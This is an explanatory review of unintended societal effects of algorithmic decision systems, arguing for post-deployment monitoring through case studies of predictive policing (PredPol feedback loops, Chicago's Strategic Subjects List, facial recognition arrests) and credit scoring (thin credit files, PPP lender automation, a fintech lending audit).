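# Unintended Societal Effects of AI Agents and the Case for Monitoring Them After Deployment

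## The claim and the terms it uses

The unintended societal effects of an AI agent are changes in people's lives, groups or institutions that result from its use but lie outside the task its makers set. For example, a lender builds a credit score to predict who will repay, but once many lenders rely on such scores, they also influence who can buy a house, where, and at what interest rate. These effects can be good or bad. Developers usually test an algorithm on its own task, for instance by counting how many of its predictions come true, which gives little information about its wider effects. This is the case for post-deployment monitoring, which means measuring an agent's behaviour and effects once it is in real use.

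*Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019), a review article in *Nature*, states a version of the claim that later researchers have built on. It noted that AI agents already took part in credit scoring, algorithmic trading, local policing, parole decisions, driving, online dating and drone warfare, and that scholars in several disciplines were raising the alarm about wider effects, positive and negative, "that are unanticipated by their creators". Rahwan and colleagues proposed a new field of research that would study machines roughly as biologists study animals, by watching what they do where they operate.

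The article by Rahwan and colleagues is mostly a research agenda. Much of its discussion of the six uses consists of questions, such as whether trading algorithms raise the risk of a market crash, or whether dating algorithms make couples more alike. These questions are worth investigating, but researchers need evidence from each use to determine how large the effects are, and often whether they are good or bad.

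They use "AI agent" to mean any algorithm, simple or complex, that helps people make decisions, from a points table for parole to a driverless car. In 2026 the term more often refers to a general-purpose AI agent, a system built on a large language model that uses tools to carry out many kinds of task with little supervision. Some researchers still use the broad sense. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), for example, count recommender systems and decision-support systems among the "artificial agents" in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*.

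The people who build and deploy an algorithm remain responsible for the harm it causes, even if the algorithm is called an agent. Rahwan and colleagues compare the algorithm to a dog that bites someone. The owner is legally responsible, but studying how dogs behave is still useful because it helps to predict the next bite.

### Why the effects are hard to predict

Rahwan and colleagues give three reasons: ubiquity, complexity and scale. The first reason is that algorithms now set prices, rank news, grant loans and route cars, and this variety would make their joint effects hard to study even if each algorithm were easy to understand.

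Many AI agents are hard to understand. A short program can produce a trained model that its own engineers cannot interpret. Firms also tend to keep code and data secret, so outsiders see only the inputs and outputs, and may run legal risks if they probe further. Even full access to the code would not be enough to understand an agent's behaviour, because it also depends on the agent's surroundings, which the agent may itself be changing.

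An AI agent's small influence on individual decisions can add up to a large effect when the agent is widely used. Rahwan and colleagues give the example of political misinformation, which may have little effect on society when a few people see it but a considerable one when it spreads through social media. Similarly, if a scoring system changes one decision in 100 and institutions apply it to ten million cases, 100,000 people get a different decision.

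Complexity is probably the least essential of these reasons to the claim. A parole score may be a sum of a few points that anyone could check by hand, but its effect on prisons would still depend on how parole boards use it. In such a case, the effect is hard to predict because the algorithm interacts with people and institutions.

That is why the article separates three levels of study. The first is the single machine, where a researcher might ask how a parole algorithm behaves when it scores people very unlike those in its training data. The second is groups of machines, which can do things that no machine does alone. For example, trading algorithms respond to one another faster than any human trader can, and their interaction can end in a "flash crash", a sudden plunge in prices. The third is machines together with people. A dating service's suggestions influence who meets whom, and the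 users' choices influence later suggestions. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) divides its subject in nearly the same way, into individual agents, multi-agent dynamics and human-agent interaction.

Engineers mostly test individual machines, and Yasseri and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how much this can miss. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Some played against a human and some against a bot, and the researchers told some of them the truth about their partner and lied to others. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when players were told they were facing a bot. The software was the same in both conditions, so inspecting it alone would not have revealed the difference.

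### Unintended, and unanticipated by whom?

"Unanticipated by their creators" is narrower than "unintended by their creators". The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "unanticipated consequences" in a 1936 essay, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, for outcomes, welcome or not, that the people acting did not foresee. Most writers now say "unintended consequences" and treat the two terms as synonyms. But as Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) explain in *That's important, but*, an unanticipated consequence is always unintended, while an unintended one may have been anticipated. For example, a doctor who prescribes a drug with a known side effect anticipates the side effect but does not intend it.

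*Unintended by Design* (Parvin and Pollock, 2020) summarises the three obstacles to foresight that Merton named in his essay. People may lack knowledge. They may make mistakes, for instance by assuming that what worked before will work in a new situation. Or they may care so much about the immediate result that they don't consider other results, which Merton called "the imperious immediacy of interest".

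Do and colleagues found some evidence of that last obstacle when they interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American research universities, nine of whom had released a public product. The interviewees generally thought it important to consider unintended consequences but rarely did so. They had no formal method for it, and academia rewarded fast progress and publication. All 20 had some industry experience, but they were academics, so the finding applies to the makers of credit scores or patrol software only by analogy.

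Parvin and Pollock make a harsher charge, that the phrase "unintended consequences" lets designers acknowledge a foreseeable harm and disown it at the same time. In a conversation they combined from several real ones, a colleague raises worries about surveillance and hacking with an enthusiast for centralised city traffic control, who replies that there are always unintended consequences and considers the matter closed. A composite anecdote cannot establish how common this response is, but it rightly raises the question of who failed to anticipate a supposedly unanticipated effect.

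PredPol, a program released in 2011, forecasts where crimes will occur. Critics of the police predicted that such programs would send officers back to the neighbourhoods they had always patrolled, according to The Markup (2021), a news outlet that investigates technology. Concern about statistical profiling predates PredPol. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt published *Against Prediction*, a book criticising its use in policing and punishment, in 2007 (Barnes, *Against Judgment*, a review of the book). In 2018 PredPol's co-founders published an estimate that their algorithm, had Indianapolis used it, would have targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods up to 400 percent more than White residents, The Markup found. The founders also cite their own study, which they say indicates that their methods do not lead to higher arrest rates for minorities (The Markup, 2020).

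Calling an effect "unanticipated" therefore requires saying who failed to anticipate it and when. It is hard to know what PredPol's founders foresaw in 2011, but their critics did foresee unequal targeting, and by 2018 the founders had quantified it. Observation after release is the only way to find an effect that nobody foresaw. If the makers foresaw an effect and went ahead, more measurement may help less than requiring somebody to publish the result or act on it. Unexpected benefits deserve the same suspicion, since designers, as Parvin and Pollock remark, are quick to claim ownership of consequences that turn out well.

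### Five terms for describing an effect

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a person or place is to have some outcome. Doctors use risk scores to guide treatment, banks use them to grant loans, and judges use them to decide whom to release before trial (*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*). Making a decision from a score also requires a rule, such as approving any borrower whose estimated chance of default is below 10%. Scores can predict only outcomes that somebody records, so a score meant to estimate reoffending usually estimates rearrest. The two differ because police miss some offenders and arrest some innocent people.

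Calibration is agreement between predicted and actual rates. If a lender gives 200 borrowers a 10% chance of default and about 20 of them default, the score is well calibrated. If 40 default, it understates the risk. Good overall calibration can hide errors within groups. Suppose the 200 borrowers consist of two groups of 100, with five defaults in one and 15 in the other. The total is still 20, but the score overstates the first group's risk and understates the second's. Calibration also doesn't make a score useful. A lender could give every applicant the average default rate and be perfectly calibrated, but the score wouldn't distinguish safer applicants from riskier ones.

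Checking calibration requires outcomes, which often exist for only some cases. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) coined the term "selective labels" for this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*. In their bail example, a court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if a judge has released that defendant. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the same problem at a company that made small loans. Repayment records could test a proposed algorithm where it was stricter than the human loan officers, but not where it was more generous, because the officers had refused those loans.

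A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose officers approved 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 60 of the 600 defaulted, a rate of 10%. An algorithm would have approved 650 of the same applicants. The officers also approved 550 of these, of whom 44 defaulted. They turned down the other 100, so nobody knows how many would have defaulted. The algorithm's default rate would be about 7% if all 100 had repaid and about 22% if all had defaulted. We cannot tell from the records alone whether the algorithm picks safer borrowers than the officers do.

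A feedback loop arises when an agent's outputs change the data or conditions from which it later learns or decides. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) uses speech recognition as one example. Suppose 100 people use a voice assistant, 20 of them non-native speakers whom it often misunderstands. If ten of those 20 stop using it, non-native speakers fall from 20% of users to 11%. The next version then learns from fewer of their recordings and may understand the remaining ten even less well.

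Pagan and colleagues sort loops by what the decision alters. It may change who turns up, as with the voice assistant. It may change the people themselves, as when recommended articles shift a reader's opinions. It may change only what others can observe about them, as when a repaid loan raises a credit score. It may change the outcome the system was trying to predict. Or it may control which cases enter the training data, so selective labels become part of a loop whenever a lender retrains its model only on approved borrowers. Pagan and colleagues conclude that loops can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce a bias.

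Calibration can mislead when a feedback loop alters the outcome being predicted. Suppose ten of 100 borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate. A model predicts a 13% risk, so the lender charges them more, and the higher payments push three more into default. The score now looks perfectly calibrated because it helped cause the extra defaults, and a model retrained on these records will predict 13% again.

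Identifying the three extra defaults requires a comparison with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the agent. Merton made this part of the definition in 1936, when he limited the consequences of an action, strictly speaking, to what would not have occurred without it. A before-and-after comparison is a poor substitute because the outcome might have changed anyway. If defaults fall from 10% to 8% in the same year both at a lender that adopts a new score and at similar lenders that do not, the score probably had no effect. Nobody can observe the counterfactual for a single case. As D'Amour points out, an officer who has decided an application with an algorithm's help cannot also show how the same application would have fared without it. Researchers have to estimate the counterfactual by comparing groups.

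### The six uses

The table shows how the agent's task in each use could lead to wider effects. The last two columns list possible effects worth measuring, and several of the harmful ones come from questions that Rahwan and colleagues posed.

| Use | The agent's task | Route to wider effects | Good candidate effect | Bad candidate effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policing | Forecast where crime will occur | Patrols produce the records behind the next forecast | Patrols deter crime | Officers return to the same districts whatever the true crime rate |
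| Credit scoring | Estimate the chance of repayment | Lenders see repayment only from the people they approve | Loans reach people whom older methods refused | Some groups stay shut out or pay more |
| Parole | Estimate the chance of reoffending | Officials follow the score, ignore it or override it | Fewer low-risk people stay in prison | Errors fall more heavily on one racial group |
| Trading | Buy and sell at high speed | Algorithms react to one another before people can step in | Trading becomes cheaper | Prices collapse within minutes |
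| Dating | Suggest partners | Suggestions change who meets, and users' choices shape later suggestions | More couples form across social lines | Couples become more alike |
| Driving | Control a car in traffic | One software update changes a whole fleet, and other road users adapt | Fewer crashes | One fault appears in every car at once |

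## Policing: predictions trained on the records they produce

PredPol is the best-studied example of place-based predictive policing, the use of past crime records to decide where to patrol. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes how it worked during trials in Los Angeles. When police filed a report of a burglary, car theft or theft from a vehicle, their records system sent the type, time and address to a server. Early each morning, the software used the previous 365 days of reports to score every 150-by-150-metre square in a police division. Commanders printed a map of the 20 highest-scoring squares, and officers patrolled them when they were not answering calls. New crime reports then went into the next morning's calculation.

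The score is the expected rate of crime in a square at time t:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω·e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the base rate, which is high if the square had many crimes over the past year. The sum adds a temporary boost for each earlier crime, at time tᵢ. The boost starts at θω and fades at rate ω, where θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off. Suppose a square has a base rate of 0.02 crimes a day, with θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1. A burglary today doubles the rate to 0.04, and half of the increase disappears within a week. The boost reflects the idea that burglars often return to places where they have succeeded.

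Seismologists developed this kind of model for aftershocks. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) cites Haskins's explanation that it suits earthquakes better than crime because seismographs are everywhere and so pick up an earthquake wherever it happens. Police learn of a crime only if somebody reports it or an officer comes across it. The tᵢ in the formula are therefore times of recorded crimes, and where police go partly determines which crimes are recorded.

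### How patrols can all end up in one district

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem with an urn model. One officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and visits the district of that colour. If she discovers a crime there, she adds another ball of the same colour. She is therefore more likely to visit the district with more records, and only her visits add new ones.

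Even if the two districts have identical crime rates, the officer will probably not learn this. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split of her time between A and B is equally likely, and the early draws determine which one she gets.

Now suppose she discovers a crime on 11% of visits to A and 10% of visits to B. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to be proportional to crime, which would give A 11/21 of them, or 52.4%. Let p be A's share of the balls. The chance of adding a red ball on a given day is 0.11p, and the chance of adding a black one is 0.10(1 − p), so the next ball added is red with probability

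0.11p / (0.11p + 0.10(1 − p)).

At p = 50% the expression is 52.4%, so A's share tends to rise. At the correct split, p = 52.4%, the expression is 54.8%, so A's share tends to rise further. The expression is greater than p for every value between 0 and 1, so the drift stops only when A has all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that this happens with probability 1. The drift occurs because A's higher crime rate counts twice, once in the discoveries per visit and again in the number of visits.

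The long-run result in the proof may take a very long time to appear. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, A's share needs roughly 14,000 new discoveries to reach 60%, because each new ball matters less as the urn fills up. Discarding old records speeds up the shift. Ensign and colleagues' simulations remove each ball with a probability of 1% a day. At that rate, with enough officers for random variation to average out, A's share would grow from 50% to about 59% in one year, 74% in three and 89% in six. The shift is also faster when crime rates differ more. The simulations also used two Oakland districts with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day, and within 1,000 days practically every patrol was going to the first.

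Pagan and colleagues classify this as a loop that controls which cases enter the training data. Patrols may also deter crime, which the urn model does not include. Deterrence would create a loop in the opposite direction, in which a busy square gets more officers, has fewer crimes and drops down the ranking. This is an example of performative prediction, where a forecast changes the outcome it predicts.

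### Residents' reports and the correction

Residents' reports weaken the runaway loop because they come from both districts no matter where the officer patrols. If reports reflect true crime rates and carry the same weight as the officer's discoveries, Ensign and colleagues' formula puts the 11% district's long-run share of patrols at 53.6%, close to the correct 52.4%. It puts the share for the first of the two Oakland districts at about 60%, compared with a correct share of 56.7%. The loop should therefore matter most for offences that residents rarely report, such as drug use.

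Victims' reports can also introduce bias. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that used only these reports. Districts where victims reported less received fewer predicted hotspots, regardless of how much crime they had.

Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding some of the discovered crimes. The software keeps each discovery with a probability equal to the share of patrols that went to the *other* district. Suppose 90 patrols go to A and 10 go to B. Officers discover an average of 9.9 crimes in A and one in B, a ratio of almost ten to one. Keeping 10% of A's records and 90% of B's leaves an average of 0.99 and 0.90, which matches the true ratio of 11 to 10. Survey statisticians do something similar when they give less weight to people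 they were more likely to sample. Residents' reports don't need this correction because they don't depend on where patrols went.

The correction changes only the data, so a police force could apply it without access to the vendor's code. Ensign and colleagues tried it on the PredPol algorithm in 300 simulated years. The corrected predictions varied around roughly the right values, while the uncorrected ones fluctuated wildly from run to run and did not settle at the correct rates. But the correction assumes that officers discover crime at the true rate wherever they go, and it requires records of where they went. When The Markup asked police departments for such records, only one provided more than a few days' worth.

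### Simulations of Oakland and Baltimore

Lum and Isaac (2016) ran the best-known simulation in *To predict and serve?*. To estimate drug crime without relying on police data, they combined a national survey of drug use with a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

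Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. This result reflected a pattern already in the data rather than a feedback loop, because the simulated patrols added nothing to the records. In a second run, they increased the number of crimes observed in each targeted square by 20% and fed the additions back into the algorithm. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and other squares grew larger than it had without the additions. The 20% was an assumption, so the test does not measure how many extra crimes real patrols discover.

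PredPol objected that it did not forecast drug crime. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Others asked whether a result about arrests applied to software trained on crime reports. Lum answered in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. MacDonald's objection is stronger because burglary victims, unlike drug users, have a reason to call the police, so the Oakland result may greatly overstate the feedback loop for burglary.

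Neither Lum and Isaac nor Ensign and colleagues compared PredPol with what police would otherwise have done. Many forces already used hot-spot maps, which show where recent crimes cluster. Semsar and colleagues simulated both methods in Baltimore over 300 days, under eight combinations of crime type, number of officers and reporting rate. Hot-spot maps produced feedback loops too. PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest racial gap in police presence in five. Semsar and colleagues warn that PredPol's bias grew faster, which could make it worse in the long run. By one measure, however, hot-spot maps based on a single month of crime drifted fastest in most settings. In some settings the drift was towards White neighbourhoods. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the city and its records, so Oakland's result may not hold elsewhere.

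### The field trials in Los Angeles

Mohler and colleagues tested the algorithm against human crime analysts in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day the algorithm and an analyst separately chose 20 squares, and a random draw decided which map the officers received. The maps looked the same, and neither officers nor commanders knew there were two kinds. The trials covered 510 days.

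The algorithm's forecasts were more accurate than the analyst's. In one division, the researchers could compare the two forecasts on days when officers had neither. The algorithm's squares contained 4.7% of the targeted crimes and the analyst's contained 2.1%, while randomly placed squares would have contained about 1%.

The evidence that the algorithm reduced crime is weaker. Mohler and colleagues report a 7.4% reduction at average patrol levels, or 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week. They estimated this by relating each day's crime to the minutes officers spent in the algorithm's squares. The random draw determined which map officers used, but not how long they patrolled. On high-crime days, officers have more calls to answer and less time to patrol, which could produce the same pattern without any deterrence. It is also unclear whether the algorithm outperformed the analysts. The same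 method gave a statistically insignificant 3.5% reduction for the analysts' maps, but the difference between the two estimates is smaller than its standard error. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) acknowledge that the data are too imprecise to show that the algorithm reduced crime more. This acknowledgment runs against the interests of Brantingham and Mohler, who co-founded PredPol. Three of their co-authors on the 2015 paper sat on the company's board.

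Independent evidence is scarcer. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) cites another field experiment, in which Hunt and colleagues (2014) found no reduction in property crime from predictive policing compared with ordinary hot-spot policing. The paper notes that this may be because the program did not work, the test was too small or some districts did not carry out the program properly.

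Brantingham and colleagues used the Los Angeles data to compare the race of people arrested on algorithm days and analyst days. The proportions who were Black, Latino and White did not differ significantly. Total arrests in each division were about the same or slightly lower on algorithm days. Inside the targeted squares, arrests roughly doubled on algorithm days, but those squares also had more crime. Arrests per crime were unchanged in two divisions and lower in the third.

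### Why the simulations and the trials can both be right

The simulations suggest that the algorithm concentrates patrols unfairly, while the trials found no change in the racial mix of arrests. The simulations follow the allocation of patrols over months as new records accumulate, whereas the trials compared days within the same division and the same few months. If a feedback loop had slowly distorted the records, it would have affected both the algorithm and the analysts, who worked from the same records. Semsar and colleagues make the related point that the trials did not examine where police concentrate after long use of the algorithm.

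The trials also used the analysts as their baseline. If the police were already arresting too many Black and Latino residents, the algorithm could have continued the pattern and still passed the test. Brantingham and colleagues say their study cannot determine whether the arrests themselves were biased and lacks data on stops and searches. They are optimistic about using the method elsewhere but say pessimism may be warranted if police train it on arrests or on offences where officers have discretion.

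That is close to what the urn model implies. The loop is probably weak for burglary, which police mostly learn about from victims, and deterrence may offset it. It could be strong for drug offences. The trials still give some cause for concern about burglary, because 62% of the squares the algorithm chose on a given day were on its map again 30 days later, compared with 3% of the analysts' squares. If patrols do add to the records, repeatedly choosing the same squares gives a loop more time to develop.

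### What PredPol's actual predictions showed

The Markup found millions of PredPol's predictions on an unsecured server and analysed 5.9 million of them, from 38 US cities and counties. In 20 of the 38, most White residents lived in areas that the software targeted less than the median area or not at all. The same was true of Black residents in only four of the 38 and of Latino residents in seven. The targeting resembled existing patterns of arrest, as one would expect from software trained on police records, whether or not its predictions influenced later records.

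A feedback loop also requires police to follow the predictions, and they may often not have done so. In the eleven departments that gave The Markup usable arrest data, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime that day. In Plainfield, New Jersey, which had bought the software, officers entered the target area during only 129 of 23,760 predictions, and officials said even those visits were coincidences.

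Plainfield's predictions are an unusually good test of accuracy because officers mostly ignored them. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that fewer than half a percent of 23,631 predictions matched a crime that someone later reported. The highest possible rate was only 1.4% if each crime could match just one prediction, because Plainfield had only 336 reported crimes of the relevant types in that period. The share of crimes the software predicted is a more informative measure. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) reports that the software got the type, place and time right for 34 of the 336, or 10%. The Markup judged this slightly better than throwing darts at a map, and argued that officers would notice most such patterns themselves.

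### Chicago's list of people

Some forecasts concern people instead of places. In March 2013, Chicago's police put 426 people on a Strategic Subjects List, which was meant to identify those at highest risk of gun violence. The first version of the model used two numbers: how many homicide victims a person had been arrested with, and how many victims had been arrested with one of that person's co-arrestees. Police then adjusted the list by hand. Lum and Isaac describe the case of Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man on the list who had no violent criminal record. A police commander came to his home to warn him not to commit any more crimes.

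Saunders and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, compared the people on the list with similar people who were not on it. They could do this because police had left some people with high scores off the list. The researchers weighted the unlisted group to resemble the listed group in age, race, arrest history and police contact, and adjusted statistically for the remaining differences in risk score.

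Over the following year, people on the list were neither more nor less likely to be shot or killed than the comparison group, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers used the list to find suspects for unsolved shootings. In its summary *Individuals*, the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy gives closer surveillance of those listed as another possible reason. After the list appeared, homicides in the city fell by about four a month. But Saunders and colleagues found similar drops when they tested start dates several months earlier or later, so they attributed the fall to an existing trend.

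The police had done little to turn the list into a prevention programme. District commanders received no specific instructions on using it, and nobody mentioned it in more than two thirds of the 48 management presentations that the researchers observed. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the police replied that RAND had tested a very early version, which had since changed considerably. The findings may therefore not apply to later versions, but the police had still put the early version into use without deciding what officers should do with it.

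The Chicago model could also have created a feedback loop, although Saunders and colleagues did not test for one. The model counted co-arrests, so if police paid closer attention to people on the list, they could make more arrests, which could add new links and raise scores. According to The Markup, the *Chicago Sun-Times* found in 2017 that 85% of the people with the highest scores were Black men.

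### Facial recognition: a lead taken for proof

Facial recognition can lead to wrongful arrests without a feedback loop. The software compares a picture of an unknown suspect with a database and returns the most similar faces, even if the suspect is not in the database. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after a search matched a blurry image from a shop's camera with his driving-licence photo. A security contractor who had only watched the video then picked him out of a set of photographs. This apparent confirmation added little evidence, because the software had selected Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video. Police held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a facial recognition match, or on a photo line-up that directly follows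 one.

### What police dropped, what they still use and what the EU bans

Several prominent programs have ended. Chicago retired its list in 2019, and Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and planned to close at the end of 2023, according to The Markup. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving Geolitica's customers to a similar product. SoundThinking said it had not bought the source code of Geolitica's prediction model, so the published studies of PredPol may not apply to its replacement. Baltimore has used predictive tools since about 2018, and Semsar and colleagues (2026) criticise its police for adopting them without first estimating their long-term effects on the city.

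Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has barred police from using AI to assess a person's risk of committing a crime if the assessment is based solely on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal data, or on personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Forecasts about places, such as PredPol's, generally fall outside the ban. Chicago's first list would be hard to classify under this rule because the model estimated who was likely to be killed, but some officers apparently used it to look for suspects in shootings.

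## Credit scoring: who gets loans and at what price

A credit score estimates the risk that a borrower won't repay. Lenders in the late 1800s sorted borrowers by moral character as well as financial standing, as Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi (2026) recount in *Risk, Data, Alignment*. Lenders began to treat creditworthiness as a statistical risk only in the 1950s, once personal records were standardized enough to compute with. In the United States, the three-digit FICO score became the norm. Some online lenders now use machine learning models with thousands of variables and let software approve and price loans with no human involved.

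Suppose someone applies online for a one-year loan. The lender takes her income from the form and her borrowing history from a credit bureau, a company that collects such records. A model trained on earlier borrowers turns these data into an estimated chance of default, say 8%. The lender refuses anyone above a cutoff of, say, 9%, so it approves her. The estimate also determines her interest rate. If borrowers who default repay nothing and the lender wants a 5% return, it needs a rate r such that

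(1 − 0.08) × (1 + r) = 1.05,

which gives 14.1%. Someone with an estimated risk of 4% would pay 9.4%. A year later the borrower has repaid or defaulted, and the lender adds the result to the data for its next model.

Applicants refused at the score cutoff leave no repayment record, a problem known as selective labels. A lender will eventually see defaults if its model underestimates a group's risk, but if the model overestimates the risk so much that the lender refuses the whole group, the lender's records will never show the mistake.

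### Thin credit files

Some applicants have a thin credit file, meaning that they have borrowed little or that the credit bureau has few records of it. A thin file can keep people from getting a loan even if the score is well calibrated. Imagine two groups of 200 applicants, each with 100 people who have a 4% chance of default and 100 who have a 16% chance. The lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of default is below 9%. The first group has long credit histories, so the model can separate the safer applicants from the riskier ones, and the lender approves the safer 100. The second group has thin files, so the model gives everyone the average, 10%, and the lender refuses all 200, including 100 people who are as safe as those it approved in the first group. If the cutoff were 12%, the lender would approve everyone in the second group, including the 100 whose actual risk is above the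 cutoff.

Widely used American credit scores predict default less precisely for historically under-served groups, mainly because these groups' credit records contain less information. How well the models fit these groups, including the effect of the ban on using race as a variable, matters less. By one estimate for the US mortgage market, equally precise scores would cut the disparities in approval rates and in misallocated credit by about half. The estimate comes from an economic model of lending and depends on assumptions about how lenders would respond to better information.

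A more sophisticated algorithm cannot recover a borrowing history that does not exist. Refusals also help keep applicants' credit files thin, because repaying a loan is one of the main ways to build a history. This feedback loop affects individual applicants even if the lender never retrains its model.

### Who gains from more flexible models

When a lender adopts a better model, people's interest rates change even though their risk of default has not. Suppose an older model estimates an 8% risk for everyone in a pool of borrowers, and a newer one correctly separates them into two halves with risks of 5% and 11%. The safer half's interest rate falls from 14.1% to 10.5%. The riskier half would have to pay 18.0%, or would get no loan if the lender rejects anyone with a risk above 9%. If one racial group has more people in the riskier half, the new model widens the gap between groups even though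 it makes fewer mistakes.

In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) compared traditional and machine learning models for predicting default on US mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than other borrowers to gain from the switch to machine learning. In a simple simulated credit market, machine learning also increased the differences in interest rates between and within racial groups.

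This could happen in two ways. A flexible model might infer a borrower's race from a combination of permitted variables and use it to predict default. Or it might capture more complicated relationships between those variables and default, such as a debt that is harmless at one income but risky at another. Fuster and colleagues attribute the changes mainly to these relationships, so searching a model for hidden proxies for race would miss most of the effect. They predict what would happen if lenders switched, and their result does not imply that the new scores are wrong.

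### Automation and loans to Black-owned firms

The main evidence that automation can widen access to credit comes from the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), in which lenders had no need to predict default. The PPP lent more than $800 billion to small American businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic. Private lenders issued the loans, but the government guaranteed them in full, and each loan was a fixed percentage of the firm's payroll. Lenders still had to decide whom to serve first, because they received 100 or even 1,000 times their usual number of applications.

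Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) compared lenders by how much they had automated tasks such as payroll checks in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*. They estimated business owners' race from names and locations. Black-owned firms received 3.3% of the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) loans from small banks, 6.2% of those from the four largest banks and 26.5% of those from fintech lenders, the online firms that automate most. Fintech lenders made 17.4% of all PPP loans but 53.6% of the loans to Black-owned firms.

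These shares could just mean that Black owners applied to fintech lenders more often. To test this, Howell and colleagues used about 280,000 applications that Lendio, an online marketplace, had sent to banks and fintech lenders almost at random. Fintech lenders were equally likely to fund Black-owned firms and others. At conventional lenders, Black-owned firms were 3.9 percentage points less likely to get the loan. Black-owned firms were also 5.8 points more likely to end up with no PPP loan at all, which means many of the firms that banks turned away did not get one elsewhere.

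Some smaller banks in the study handed their loan processing to a software company partway through the programme. The share of their loans going to Black-owned firms, initially 4.4%, rose by 6 percentage points relative to similar banks that did not automate. This is the strongest evidence that automation itself made the difference, because it compares the same banks before and after they automated.

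Cost is part of the explanation, because automated lenders can afford to make smaller loans, which Black-owned firms were more likely to need, and to serve neighbourhoods with few bank branches. But automation still raised the share by 4.3 percentage points after Howell and colleagues adjusted for loan size, location and other firm characteristics. The effect was larger in places with more anti-Black prejudice, which they measured with racially biased Google searches and tests of bias, among other things. This suggests that some bank staff had been discriminating when they chose which applications to process, and that software left them fewer such choices.

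The banks presumably automated to cope with the flood of applications, so the gain for Black-owned firms looks like a good unintended effect. It does not show whether algorithms that predict default are fair, because PPP lenders bore no risk of default. One of the researchers worked for Ocrolus, which analyses financial documents for lenders and supplied some of the data, but the comparison of banks before and after automation did not depend on the bank statements from Ocrolus.

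### An audit of 79,251 loans

Outsiders can rarely test a lender's risk estimates, because they lack the data behind them. For *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), Coots, Bartlett and colleagues obtained much of this data from a large American fintech platform whose software approves and prices personal loans without human intervention. They examined 79,251 three-year loans from 2019. For each loan, they had the monthly repayments and every variable the platform used to estimate risk, though the platform withheld the risk score itself.

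A gap in approval rates or interest rates between groups doesn't prove that a lender applied different standards to them, because the groups' risks may differ. A gap in default rates doesn't prove it either. Suppose a lender estimates everyone's risk perfectly and approves all applicants whose risk of default is below 9%. If most approved applicants in one group have a 2% risk and most in another have an 8% risk, the second group will default about four times as often, although the lender applied the same standard to both. Statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality. The average borrower in a group may be far from the cutoff, so the group's average default rate is weak evidence of where the cutoff was.

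Coots and colleagues therefore used a profit-based test, an idea from the economist Gary Becker. A lender that prices accurately charges riskier borrowers just enough extra interest to cover their additional defaults. In the example, borrowers with a 2% risk pay 7.1% and those with an 8% risk pay 14.1%, and the lender earns 5% on both. If a lender earns more on one group than on another, it has probably overcharged the first group for its risk.

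The table shows the results. The return is the annualised internal rate of return, which accounts for the size and timing of repayments.

| Borrowers | Default rate | Average interest rate (APR) | Lender's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
| White | 10.7% | 19.4% | between 8.3% and 8.8% |
| Hispanic | 12.4% | 20.3% | between 8.3% and 8.8% |
| Asian | 10.6% | 19.1% | between 8.3% and 8.8% |
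| Men | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% |
| Women | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% |

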